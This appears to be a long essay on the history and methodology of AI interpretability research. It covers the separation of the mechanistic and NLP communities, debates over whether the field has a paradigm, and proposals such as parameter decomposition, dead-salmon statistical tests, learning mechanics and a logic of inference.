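Anthropic had meanwhile moved some way towards DeepMind's standard by using its theory to predict a result that anyone could measure without accepting the theory. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. As they had predicted, its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations, and it largely reverted when they removed the new concepts from the workspace.

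The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to do before such a result exists. Anthropic's researchers are willing to follow a striking pattern for a long time because they expect it to lead to useful findings, and they continued despite a success rate of a quarter in 2025. DeepMind's team wants an early sign that the pattern matters. Both sides can check Nanda's prediction about the lens, since he made it before using the lens to audit Gemini. If the lens repeatedly helps researchers find correct explanations that they would have missed by reading the model's written reasoning, research driven by curiosity will have produced a tool that also passes DeepMind's test.

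## Separate research communities and what the separation cost

Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's interpretability teams disagree about how to judge progress, but they read and reproduce each other's work. Elsewhere in the field, researchers have often been unaware of each other's work. In the early 2020s, two communities studied the insides of language models with similar methods but different vocabularies, while a third group tested explanations on users.

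### Where the groups publish

Human-computer interaction (HCI) researchers present their experiments at their own field's conferences. The apartment experiments and Kaur's study of data scientists both appeared at CHI, the largest of these. Research on explainable AI as a whole is more scattered, and Suh and colleagues searched for it in a general research database.

By 2016, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were publishing analyses of what neural networks learn about grammar. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the two communities that study language models, says that many of these researchers struggled to find an audience at first. That changed after the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, which drew one of the largest followings of any workshop at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. In 2020 the ACL gave the subject its own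 conference track, "Interpretability and Analysis". *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) reports that the track grew from 90 papers in 2020 to 160 in 2023 at the two leading NLP conferences.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers first gathered around Distill, the online journal that published *Zoom In*. Anthropic's team later posted its work on its own website, and others wrote for LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, talked on Discord and Slack, and met at invitation-only workshops. Until mid-2023, mechanistic researchers rarely published in academic venues. Some people in AI safety argued against publishing because they feared the findings would help others build dangerous systems.

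### What Distill tried to reward

The journal Distill ran from 2016 to 2021. Its article *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid* criticises academic publishing for still centring on the PDF, which can't contain diagrams that respond to the reader. The editors believed institutions undervalued clear explanations and interactive articles because they didn't see them as real publications. Publishing this work in a journal could earn researchers academic credit for it. Distill also offered $10,000 prizes for outstanding work in communicating and refining ideas.

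Distill (2018) reported more than a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper. That citation average would have put it in the top 2% of academic journals, although the editors called the comparison somewhat unfair to larger journals.

In July 2021, the editors of Distill announced a one-year hiatus, which later became indefinite. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and two others drafted the essay explaining why (Distill, 2021). The editors no longer believed that a journal changed who received credit. In their view, open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and conservative ones hadn't changed their minds. They thought the real obstacle was the effort and the rare combination of scientific and design skills that such articles require.

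Running the journal also put its volunteer editors in awkward positions, and more than one burned out. They had spent more than 50 hours improving some early articles, and then had to accept or reject work they had helped to shape. Many of the articles were their own, which critics saw as self-promotion, so they held back several others that they thought readers would value.

The editors now recommended self-publication for most papers. They argued that colleagues give faster and more constructive criticism than overworked referees. That may well be true, but colleagues have often read the same papers as the author. A referee from another community is more likely to know of older work the author has missed.

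### How two communities came to study language models

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits, then a new idea in computer vision, from saliency maps. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain that people in machine learning at the time treated image classification as the core of their subject and language as an application. At a leading machine learning conference in 2020, more than three times as many papers referred to the main computer vision conference as to any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

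In 2021, Olah and his colleagues turned to language models. Other researchers had already spent about five years relating these models' behaviour to their neurons, attention heads and layers. Many of the people who followed Olah's group came from outside NLP or even outside machine learning. They worried that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence and hoped that understanding it would help. Their tutorials often began the history of the subject in 2021 or 2022. Many NLP researchers didn't know that the new community existed, and their absence from its forums may have looked like a lack of interest.

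The word "mechanistic" came to have four meanings, two about methods and two about people. Suppose that an NLP laboratory ablates neurons to find out how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, while a group from an AI safety forum trains a linear probe and does no intervention. Which of the two is mechanistic depends on the meaning:

| Meaning | What it covers | NLP laboratory's ablation study | Safety group's probe |
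|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | Yes | No |
| Broad technical | Any research on a network's activations or weights | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the mechanistic community | No | Yes |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models | Yes | Yes |

Some researchers want a still stricter technical definition that would require a complete causal path from input to output. Most early mechanistic work would not meet it. Induction heads, for example, help a model continue "ABABA" with "B", but a complete account would also need to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it turns what the heads copy into a prediction.

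The cultural meanings of "mechanistic" led to some odd classifications. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda described activation patching as mechanistic. He credited the technique to a paper that used it to edit facts stored in a model, but he did not describe that paper as mechanistic. Two other groups had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. The NLP researcher Jacob Andreas guessed that "mechanistic" mainly described an author's social network.

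Mechanistic researchers began publishing at academic conferences in 2023, and NLP researchers publicly complained that the newcomers ignored earlier work. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, made this complaint about a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others, though he called the paper important. Hendrycks later attacked mechanistic interpretability, so the complaints didn't follow a clear technical boundary between the two communities. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), mechanistic researchers replied that detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into a model's behaviour. The paper also says that many people now call probing a mechanistic method, although NLP researchers used it long before the term "mechanistic interpretability" existed.

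By 2024, many NLP researchers had adopted the label "mechanistic interpretability" for their own work. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who are NLP researchers but consulted Olah and Nanda, give some unflattering reasons for this, including grants, eager students and free pizza.

### Measuring influence on language processing

NLP researchers who study interpretability have faced a different criticism, that their findings rarely help anyone build a better system. To test this, Mosbach and colleagues built a citation network of 185,384 papers, made up of every paper from the two leading NLP conferences between 2018 and 2023 and the papers that cited them or that they cited. They also surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom didn't work on interpretability.

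Average citation counts can mislead because a few famous papers may receive most of the citations. The researchers therefore calculated how often a randomly chosen interpretability paper had more citations than a randomly chosen paper on another topic from the same year. If two interpretability papers had 10 and 2 citations and two translation papers had 5 and 1, the interpretability paper would have more citations in three of the four possible pairings, or 75%. The actual figure against machine translation for 2023 was 57.1%. Only papers on ethics and on large language models ranked higher than interpretability papers that year. Most citations to interpretability papers came from papers on other topics, although this is also true of other parts of NLP.

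In the survey, only nine people said that interpretability research didn't affect their work. Of the respondents who worked on other topics, 60% said it gave them research ideas, and 65% said it changed how they thought about what models can and can't do. Most respondents thought that NLP would have progressed more slowly over the previous five years without interpretability research, but few thought progress would have been impossible. People who worked on interpretability rated its contribution lower than others did. Nearly a third of respondents considered it unimportant for engineering large language models.

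The most-cited papers fit that last answer. Of the 50 most-cited papers on other topics, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper, according to labels from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar. The researchers found more influence among less-cited papers. Of 456 papers on other topics that drew heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers, more than 33% proposed new methods.

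These results are evidence against the claim that interpretability has no practical influence, but the study defines interpretability very broadly, including research on how models behave and how robust they are. For example, some of the new methods reduce social bias and cite datasets for measuring stereotypes, which researchers can use without looking inside a network. The figures are therefore weaker evidence about the influence of work on internal mechanisms. The survey may also have attracted people who already cared about interpretability, and 41% of respondents were PhD students.

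The study can't show how often the communities cite each other. Its starting set left out BlackboxNLP, the machine learning conferences, forum posts and laboratory websites, and therefore much of the mechanistic literature. Some respondents named such posts as influences, so ideas were reaching NLP researchers that way. Measuring citations in both directions would require adding those sources to the network and labelling each paper by community, which is difficult now that both communities use the same name.

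*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives a rough idea of the relative sizes of the literatures. It reviews more than 300 works, mostly on the internal parts of networks. Only one of its 21 subsections is about circuits, and only four owe much to the AI safety community. These counts depend on how the reviewers divided up the subject and don't measure who read whom.

### Old ideas under new names

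That count comes from Stephen Casper, one of the reviewers, who used it to argue that safety researchers had cut themselves off. He published his criticism, *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (Casper, 2023), on the AI Alignment Forum, where they would see it. He had often heard safety researchers advise newcomers to start a project instead of spending much time on the literature. As a result, he argued, the community had reinvented or renamed several existing lines of research.

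Casper's most detailed example is superposition. In 2012, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described how networks mix different properties of the input across the same neurons. They called this entanglement, and many researchers then looked for ways to disentangle the properties. In 2016, Arora and colleagues used "polysemous" for words with several meanings and "superposition" for the vectors that represent them. *Zoom In* mentioned the work on disentanglement only briefly and without citations. Casper accepts that Olah and his colleagues seem to have known about this work and that they discussed it more thoroughly in 2022. He objects that two groups ended up working on the same problem under different names.

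Disentanglement and superposition overlap but aren't identical. Räuker and colleagues describe disentanglement as an attempt to bring neurons and concepts closer to a one-to-one match. Superposition added a specific explanation of why neurons mix concepts, which is that a network storing three features in two neurons can't match them one to one.

Researchers in the older literature had already proved that no method can disentangle features without labels unless it makes assumptions about both the model and the data. Sparse autoencoders make such assumptions, chiefly that only a few features are active at once, so the proof doesn't rule them out. But it gave researchers an early reason to check whether two training runs would find the same features, as Paulo and Belrose did in 2025.

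Another of Casper's examples is contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find out from a model's activations whether it represents a statement as true. They gave the model each question with the answer "yes" and again with the answer "no", then trained a classifier so that its probabilities for the two versions added up to about 1, with one clearly higher than the other. Casper considers the approach promising but says it is a probe trained on contrasting pairs and should have had a name that made this clear. Others had already trained probes without labels, and the paper did not engage with the literature on probing.

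By 2018, NLP researchers had also found that a badly designed probe can seem to extract more information from random vectors than from a trained network's representations, and they responded with better baselines. The Bristol group's 2025 test on random networks exposed much the same weakness in sparse autoencoders. Anyone who knew the earlier result had good reason to use a random network as a baseline for autoencoders from the start.

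Casper's post drew both praise and objections. He had also claimed that explaining a circuit amounts to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, which was already a mature field. One commenter agreed that mechanistic researchers might learn from that field but thought "reinventing" was far too strong a word. Another thought that reinventing and reframing ideas is valuable. Researchers can also publish on the same topic without doing the same technical work, and nobody can read everything. These replies are reasonable for superposition, where the new work added a hypothesis. They are weaker for probing, because the omitted literature explained how such methods go wrong. In both cases, there is clearer evidence of missing credit and confusing vocabulary than of wasted experiments.

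### What separation made possible

Working outside academic venues also gave mechanistic researchers freedom. Cammarata's team spent months on ten neurons and published the results as a long interactive article, which reviewers who expected a benchmark score might have rejected. NLP researchers had trouble finding an audience early on, which suggests that the mainstream wasn't always welcoming.

Some of the new work impressed the older community. NLP researchers had described what individual attention heads do, but research on induction heads explained how pairs of heads work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that mechanistic researchers more often used causal tests to check what attention patterns seemed to show. They credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular and bringing in money, including millions of dollars from charities linked to effective altruism, a movement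 that tries to do the most good with limited resources. They warn that some of this money could disappear if AI safety researchers lose faith in the approach.

Separate communities can also try different ideas, so the field doesn't depend on one approach. But the mechanistic community was fairly uniform. Anthropic's results with sparse autoencoders in 2023 prompted many similar projects, and many of the problems that emerged later affected all of these projects at once. Casper had argued that reading more widely would help researchers avoid all relying on the same approach.

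### Attempts to join the groups

In 2023, BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to a panel on the divide. At the panel, Nanda conceded that his community had become interested in peer-reviewed machine learning conferences but not in specialist NLP venues. The ACL's preprint rules had deterred some people, but the ACL changed them in 2024.

Contact between the communities became closer in 2025. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) set out a joint research agenda. Its contributors included both Nanda and Casper, and came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, EleutherAI, MIT, Harvard and elsewhere. The agenda appeared in September in an academic journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. In August, Goodfire and Anthropic had organised a meeting of academic and industry researchers called "Interpretability: the next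 5 years", for which Potts wrote his assessment of the field's sceptics.

The competition at BlackboxNLP that year is better evidence of cooperation than a joint agenda, which people can sign without changing how they work. NLP researchers founded the workshop, and its competition required entrants to test their methods on the same Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues involved people from both communities, including Naomi Saphra. Casper had accused safety researchers of neglecting Bengio's work on entanglement, and Bengio was one of the survey's senior advisers. The survey traces the subject back to the 1980s and connects sparse autoencoders with decades of earlier work on sparse coding. It also colours representative citations by whether they were formally published, so readers can see how much of the evidence has not been peer reviewed.

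HCI researchers remain less involved. Some of the people Mosbach and colleagues surveyed in 2024 asked for more user studies and more collaboration with experts in other fields. None of the fifteen chapters in the 2026 survey is devoted to experiments with users.

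## Whether interpretability really lacks a paradigm

Olah and colleagues called interpretability pre-paradigmatic in 2020, and Anthropic's researchers were still doing so in 2025. That year Lee Sharkey, who had led the joint research agenda on open problems, disagreed. Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), the written version of a talk at Google DeepMind, argues that mechanistic interpretability has had a paradigm from the start, though not a very good one.

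### An inheritance from neuroscience

Sharkey thinks the field took almost all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, an older tradition that models thought with networks of simple units. Researchers in those fields already held that networks represent things, that one representation can spread over many neurons, and that several representations can be superimposed. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel worked out what visual neurons do by finding what made them fire, and interpretability researchers use dataset examples in the same way. Neuroscientists burn, cool or stimulate brain tissue much as interpretability researchers ablate parts of a network. The standards are similar too, since both fields count finding a neuron with an interesting response as a contribution. For example, neuroscientists reported a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron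 in 2005, and interpretability researchers reported a "Donald Trump" neuron in 2021.

Within this paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes two "waves", or small local paradigms. The first lasted from about 2012 to 2021. Some people in deep learning doubted that networks contained any interesting structure, so documenting some, as the work on InceptionV1 did, was a legitimate contribution. Polysemantic neurons brought this wave to a crisis. Sharkey finds it curious that they caused so much trouble, because neuroscientists had been describing similar neurons since perhaps 1998 under the name "mixed selectivity". The second wave began in 2022 with work on superposition, followed by work on sparse autoencoders.

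He believes that the second wave entered its own crisis in 2025. Besides the lack of a definition of a feature and the splitting and absorption of latents, he points out that researchers have no coherent account of a representation that spans several layers or attention heads. He thinks DeepMind's disappointing results with autoencoders finally brought on the crisis.

His argument depends on treating the field as a branch of neuroscience. He concedes that, as a branch of machine learning, it could "very validly be said to be pre-paradigmatic", because researchers are still fighting for its recognition there and establishing agreed facts and practices.

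### How well the argument holds up

The history of sparse autoencoders gives Sharkey some support, because it looks a lot like what Kuhn called puzzle-solving. When researchers found that the sparsity penalty made autoencoders underestimate how strongly features were active, several groups proposed fixes, and they could compare those fixes without debating again what a network is.

The standard inherited from neuroscience is the weakest part of his case. A neuron with an interesting response impressed Olah's group, but Leavitt and Morcos objected to this kind of evidence. In Kuhn's account, a mature paradigm determines which solutions researchers accept. Kuhn also came to believe that even early schools have paradigms of some sort, so inheriting a standard doesn't show that interpretability has a mature paradigm.

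The second wave hasn't ended as Kuhn's crises usually do, either. Some researchers have returned to single neurons, others have built new tools, and DeepMind's team has turned to practical tasks. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe a split between an "ambitious" camp that wants a full explanatory theory and a "pragmatic" camp that mostly wants targeted interventions. They add that the mechanistic community still has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description.

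Readers of Sharkey's essay raised other objections. One with a background in neuroscience noted that most of the inherited ideas date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when neuroscience, psychology and AI were less separate, so crediting them to neuroscience is a stretch. The same reader thought some of the shared methods were too general to prove that interpretability got them from neuroscience, because nearly every science raises or lowers some quantity and observes the effect. Another complained that Sharkey had left out the rest of explainable AI, whose researchers had already written about many of the problems he lists.

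Several readers objected mostly to the vocabulary. One suggested saying that the field "lacks good paradigms". Another wanted to keep a single word for fields that have no satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter, because people in such fields should plan their research differently. Adam Shai, a researcher who agreed with much of the essay, asked what difference the label makes to an ordinary researcher, and Sharkey wasn't sure that it makes any. Sharkey and these critics agree on the main point, that the field's current concepts are inadequate.

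### Parameter decomposition

Sharkey's tentative candidate for a third wave is parameter decomposition. A sparse autoencoder splits up a network's activations, whereas parameter decomposition splits up its weights:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₖ

W stands for all the network's weights, and each P is a component that should carry out one mechanism. Infinitely many sets of components add up to W, so the method searches for a set in which each component is as simple as possible and each input needs as few components as possible. For example, if one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, a researcher should be able to ablate it when the network adds two numbers without changing the answer.

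An invented layer with two inputs and two outputs shows how the choice works:

y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂

y₂ = x₁ + 2x₂

One component could add 1.5(x₁ + x₂) to both outputs, while a second adds 0.5(x₁ − x₂) to y₁ and subtracts it from y₂. Together they sum to the original layer. If the data contains only inputs like (1, 1) and (1, −1), each input needs just one component, because the other contributes zero. Splitting the layer by output neuron would reproduce the weights equally well, but every input would need both halves to get both outputs right. If the data instead contained only (1, 0) and (0, 1), splitting by input neuron would be best. The mechanisms therefore depend on the data as well as the weights.

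In this approach, a feature is a property of the input that activates a mechanism. Sharkey hopes this will address several problems of autoencoders at once. The components must add up to a fixed set of weights, which should limit how finely they can split, whereas an autoencoder can always have more latents. A mechanism can also span several layers without special treatment.

Shai doubted that this was much of a departure. He replaced "parameter" with "activation" in part of the essay and found that the argument still read well. Another reader expected the method to leave one large component that nobody could explain, much as autoencoders leave an error. A third asked what happens if two unrelated mechanisms need the same weight. For example, if both need a weight at its full value of 2, their two components add up to 4, and something else has to cancel the excess. In the worst case, the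 method might merge everything into a single component identical to the original network.

Sharkey acknowledged that the method was not yet scalable or robust enough to show that it solves these problems in practice. A 2025 follow-up by Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Sharkey, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the method more robust but still tested it on small models. The method doesn't seem to have become standard since. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews what researchers use to explain networks, from neurons and features to circuits and patterns across populations of neurons, and doesn't mention parameter components. The review is short, though, so the omission is only weak evidence about the method's standing and doesn't show whether the method has merit.

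### Neuroscience's methods on a known machine

If interpretability did inherit its methods from neuroscience, it matters whether those methods work. Brains are a poor test because nobody knows the right answers to check the results against. One of Sharkey's readers recommended *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the methods on a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely.

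Jonas and Kording used the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles. Enthusiasts had reconstructed its wiring from microscope images, so the two researchers could simulate its 3,510 transistors and record all of them. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

They first removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Some removals stopped every game, some stopped none, and some stopped only one, such as Donkey Kong. The chip has no part specific to Donkey Kong, though a researcher could infer one from this result. Its transistors make up general-purpose parts, such as the circuit that adds numbers, and different games use those parts in different ways.

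Jonas and Kording also compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the pixel the chip had most recently displayed. Some transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, even though their actual role was only very indirectly related to the picture. Another method reduced all the recordings to a few recurring patterns. It picked up real signals, including the clock that synchronizes the chip, but fell far short of explaining how the chip carries out a program. They concluded that such methods can reveal interesting structure without producing a meaningful understanding of the system, however much data researchers collect.

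The chip differs from a neural network in ways that limit the comparison. Engineers designed the chip to run any program, and the differences between Donkey Kong and Pitfall are in the games' code, not in the chip. A trained network stores what it has learned in its weights, so its parts may be more specialised. Researchers have also run more demanding tests on networks than Jonas and Kording ran on the chip, such as setting the weights of a curve detector by hand. The study is strongest as a warning that a component may have a much more general job even if removing it stops a particular behaviour.

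Neuroscientists have better experiments than removing one part at a time, and Hu and colleagues describe two. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one brain region stops the song at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions downstream, which made the silenced region look more necessary than it was. In mice preparing a movement, researchers silenced one side of a motor area and then both. Activity quickly returned to its earlier pattern after one side was silenced, but when both were, it didn't recover before the time to move. Only the comparison shows that either side can keep the plan and restore it to the other. Interpretability researchers face a similar problem when they remove attention heads and backup heads take over, so comparing several interventions could help them too.

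Neuroscience and machine learning now influence each other. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes neuroscience as increasingly concerned with prediction and machine learning with causal explanation, each borrowing the other's methods. In October 2026, The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* reported a citation analysis that found the connection between the fields was real and gaining momentum but needed to be broader.

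*Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) appeared in The Transmitter a day later. In it, David Sussillo describes how the two fields diverged and where they might still meet. His own work illustrates the divergence. In 2013 he and Omri Barak analysed trained networks by following how their activity moves over time. Sharkey calls this research highly mechanistic and says it may have been overlooked because it was so close to neuroscience. Shai's more technical explanation is that the method works only for recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, and probably can't be applied to ordinary image classifiers.

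### Explanations as statistical estimates

Neuroscientists have also seen explanations turn out to describe nothing. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found places in its brain whose signal seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. A scanner measures many places at once, and the analysis had not corrected for this. If someone runs 1,000 tests at the usual 5% threshold and there is nothing to find, about 50 will still look significant.

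*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same trouble, as the plausible saliency maps and autoencoder latents from random networks show. The researchers want people to treat an explanation as an estimate from limited data, and to test it against explicit alternatives. The simplest alternative is that the network computes nothing relevant. To test this, they apply the same method to B copies of the network with random weights and calculate

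p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 copies matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. That is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test can take fairly little compute.

They tried it with linear probes on BERT, a language model from Google, using 100 random copies for comparison. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer could they statistically distinguish the trained network from the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, the trained network did better than the random copies only in the middle layers.

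BERT's other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is already in the representations of individual words and survives a pass through random layers. The test measures only what the trained layers add. In a third experiment, on the language model Pythia-160m, the researchers randomised the layers but kept the representations of words. The last layers of the trained model encoded the locations of places significantly better than the last layers of the random copies did, so the trained model seems to have built something beyond what it got from the words.

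Passing this test is a low bar, as the researchers say themselves, because several explanations may fit a trained network equally well. They therefore ask how often an explanation gives wrong answers to a chosen set of questions, including questions about interventions:

error(e) = average over questions of the difference between the network's answer and e's answer

Suppose that two neurons, A and B, both copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either neuron is on. A circuit with only A and a circuit with only B each reproduce every output. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them, because they are the same size. If a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. When the circuits must also predict the results of this intervention and the matching one on B, only the circuit with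 both neurons makes no errors. In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

A paper that followed this proposal would state which behaviour it explains, which explanations it considered and how it measured error. It would report how well the best explanation fits, how uncertain the estimate is, and whether others fit just as well. If they did, it would present all of them. It would also include a comparison with random or partly trained networks. Researchers could still choose questions that favour the explanation they prefer, but readers could at least see the choice.

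### Virtues of a good explanation

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest one or the one that explains the most. In *Evaluating Explanations*, part of their series "The Strange Science", Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to make such preferences explicit. They list explanatory virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science, including Kuhn's. On their approach, a paper would have to show that its explanation fits the evidence and also compare it with rival explanations for accuracy, simplicity and the ability to unify separate findings.

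Virtues can conflict, as simplicity and completeness did for the circuit that chooses between two names, and a list of virtues doesn't settle how much each should count. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that researchers still need a clear definition of simplicity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts virtues as a legitimate way to narrow the choice but adds that they may fail to single out one explanation. In the example with neurons A and B, the two small circuits are mirror images, so they have the same virtues.

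### A physics of learning

Simon and colleagues propose a mathematical theory of how networks learn, which they call learning mechanics. They hope it will relate to interpretability as physics relates to biology. The theory would mostly describe training through averages and other summary quantities rather than individual features.

A very small network shows the kind of law they have in mind. It multiplies its input by one weight, a, and then by another, b. If training proceeds in tiny steps down the gradient of the loss,

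a² − b² stays constant

because every step changes both squares by the same amount. Suppose that training starts with a = 3 and b = 0, and the data requires the network to multiply its input by 20. Then a² − b² must still be 9 at the end, and the weights must multiply to 20, so training will end with a = 5 and b = 4. Anyone can work this out before training begins. Researchers have found similar conserved quantities in more realistic networks, although ordinary training breaks them slightly.

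The theory has already had practical uses. For example, researchers have used it to work out how to adjust training settings as a network gets wider, so that engineers can tune the learning rate on a small model and use it for a large one. Simon and colleagues admit that a theory of an entire language model is far off.

A paper in learning mechanics would have to make a quantitative prediction, confirm it with a simple, repeatable measurement, and state where it stops working. The field would eventually have to derive its assumptions from how networks train. Most interpretability papers couldn't meet this standard, and Simon and colleagues don't ask them to. They consider mechanistic interpretability "largely a qualitative science" and think this is natural, because nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats. Their theory would be too low-level to explain what a feature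 means.

A theory of training could still test what interpretability researchers take for granted. For example, it might show under what conditions training makes features lie along straight directions. It might also explain why a feature forms, which most interpretability papers don't address. Cammarata's idea that a neuron's new meanings develop from its old ones is also a claim about training, so the theory might support or refute it.

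### A logic of inference

In November 2026, Hu and colleagues asked for something less mathematical, an agreed set of steps from an observation to a claim about a mechanism. They present five principles, along with a more basic one about measurement. Suppose that a paper claims a direction in a language model carries the sentiment of a film review and decides the model's verdict on the film. The principles would ask for checks like these:

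| What to establish | A check for the sentiment claim |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Repeat the experiment with another reasonable kind of intervention |
| The right object | See whether single neurons or a larger group of directions explain the verdict better |
| Use | Remove the direction and see whether the verdict changes |
| Role | Predict which later activations should change and which should not |
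| Organisation | Change several parts in combination to find out how they depend on one another |
| Stability | Look for the same mechanism in other training runs and other models |

After the last check, researchers may have to return to the second one. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study of autoencoders from separate training runs, which found that individual features were unstable but the larger subspaces they occupied were reproducible. Other studies found that a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while its components changed. In such cases, the individual feature or attention head may have been the wrong thing to explain.

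A study doesn't have to address all of these questions, and it can take them in any order, which makes the scheme easy to adopt. The scheme would also stop people from presenting a successful probe as proof of a mechanism. However, Hu and colleagues don't say how large an effect has to be or how many models are enough, so two laboratories could follow every step and still disagree about whether a claim had passed. The dead-salmon proposal supplies some of the missing statistics, and the two would work well together.

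### Whether one paradigm is necessary

None of the four proposals would unite the whole field that Olah and colleagues described in 2020, because all four are about explaining networks correctly. The dead-salmon researchers explicitly exclude studies of what users understand, as well as exploratory work meant to suggest hypotheses. HCI researchers would still need their own experiments.

Kuhn valued a shared paradigm for the detailed work it makes possible, but philosophers who defend pluralism think a science can also benefit from keeping several approaches going. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher pointed out that what is best for each scientist may not be best for the community. Imagine ten teams and two methods. If all ten work on the more promising method, it succeeds with a probability of 65%. If only five do, this falls to 60%, and the other five have a 30%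 chance with the second method. Provided the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (0.4 × 0.7) = 0.72

The community does better by splitting up, although each team would have a better chance with the first method.

Hasok Chang goes further in *Is Water H₂O?* (2012). He argues that chemists abandoned phlogiston too early and lost useful questions along with it. He thinks rival systems can make up for each other's weaknesses, and their supporters can compete and borrow from one another. Kuhn himself noted that scientists who share values such as accuracy and simplicity may weigh them differently, and that this spreads the risk of backing a new theory.

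Angela Potochnik's version of pluralism may fit interpretability best. In *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), she argues that scientists simplify in different ways for different purposes, so no one description of a complicated system is best for everything. A circuit might be the right explanation of why a model produced one word. But Barez and colleagues note that most methods for finding circuits explain a single token, and that behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to summarise. A researcher who wants to know why a model gradually reasons its way to a bad plan may need a different kind of explanation, and a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis may need another.

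Different purposes don't justify every disagreement, though. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers are free to choose what to explain, what form the explanation may take and how to measure error, but once they have chosen, how well an explanation does is a matter of fact. If two papers address the same question about the same network and give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong or there isn't yet enough evidence to decide between them.

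Kitcher's argument also depends on the methods being independent. If the second method can succeed only when the first one does, splitting the teams gives a 60% chance of success, compared with 65% for keeping them together. Many groups working on sparse autoencoders after 2023 were in roughly this position, because nearly all of them relied on the same assumptions about features.
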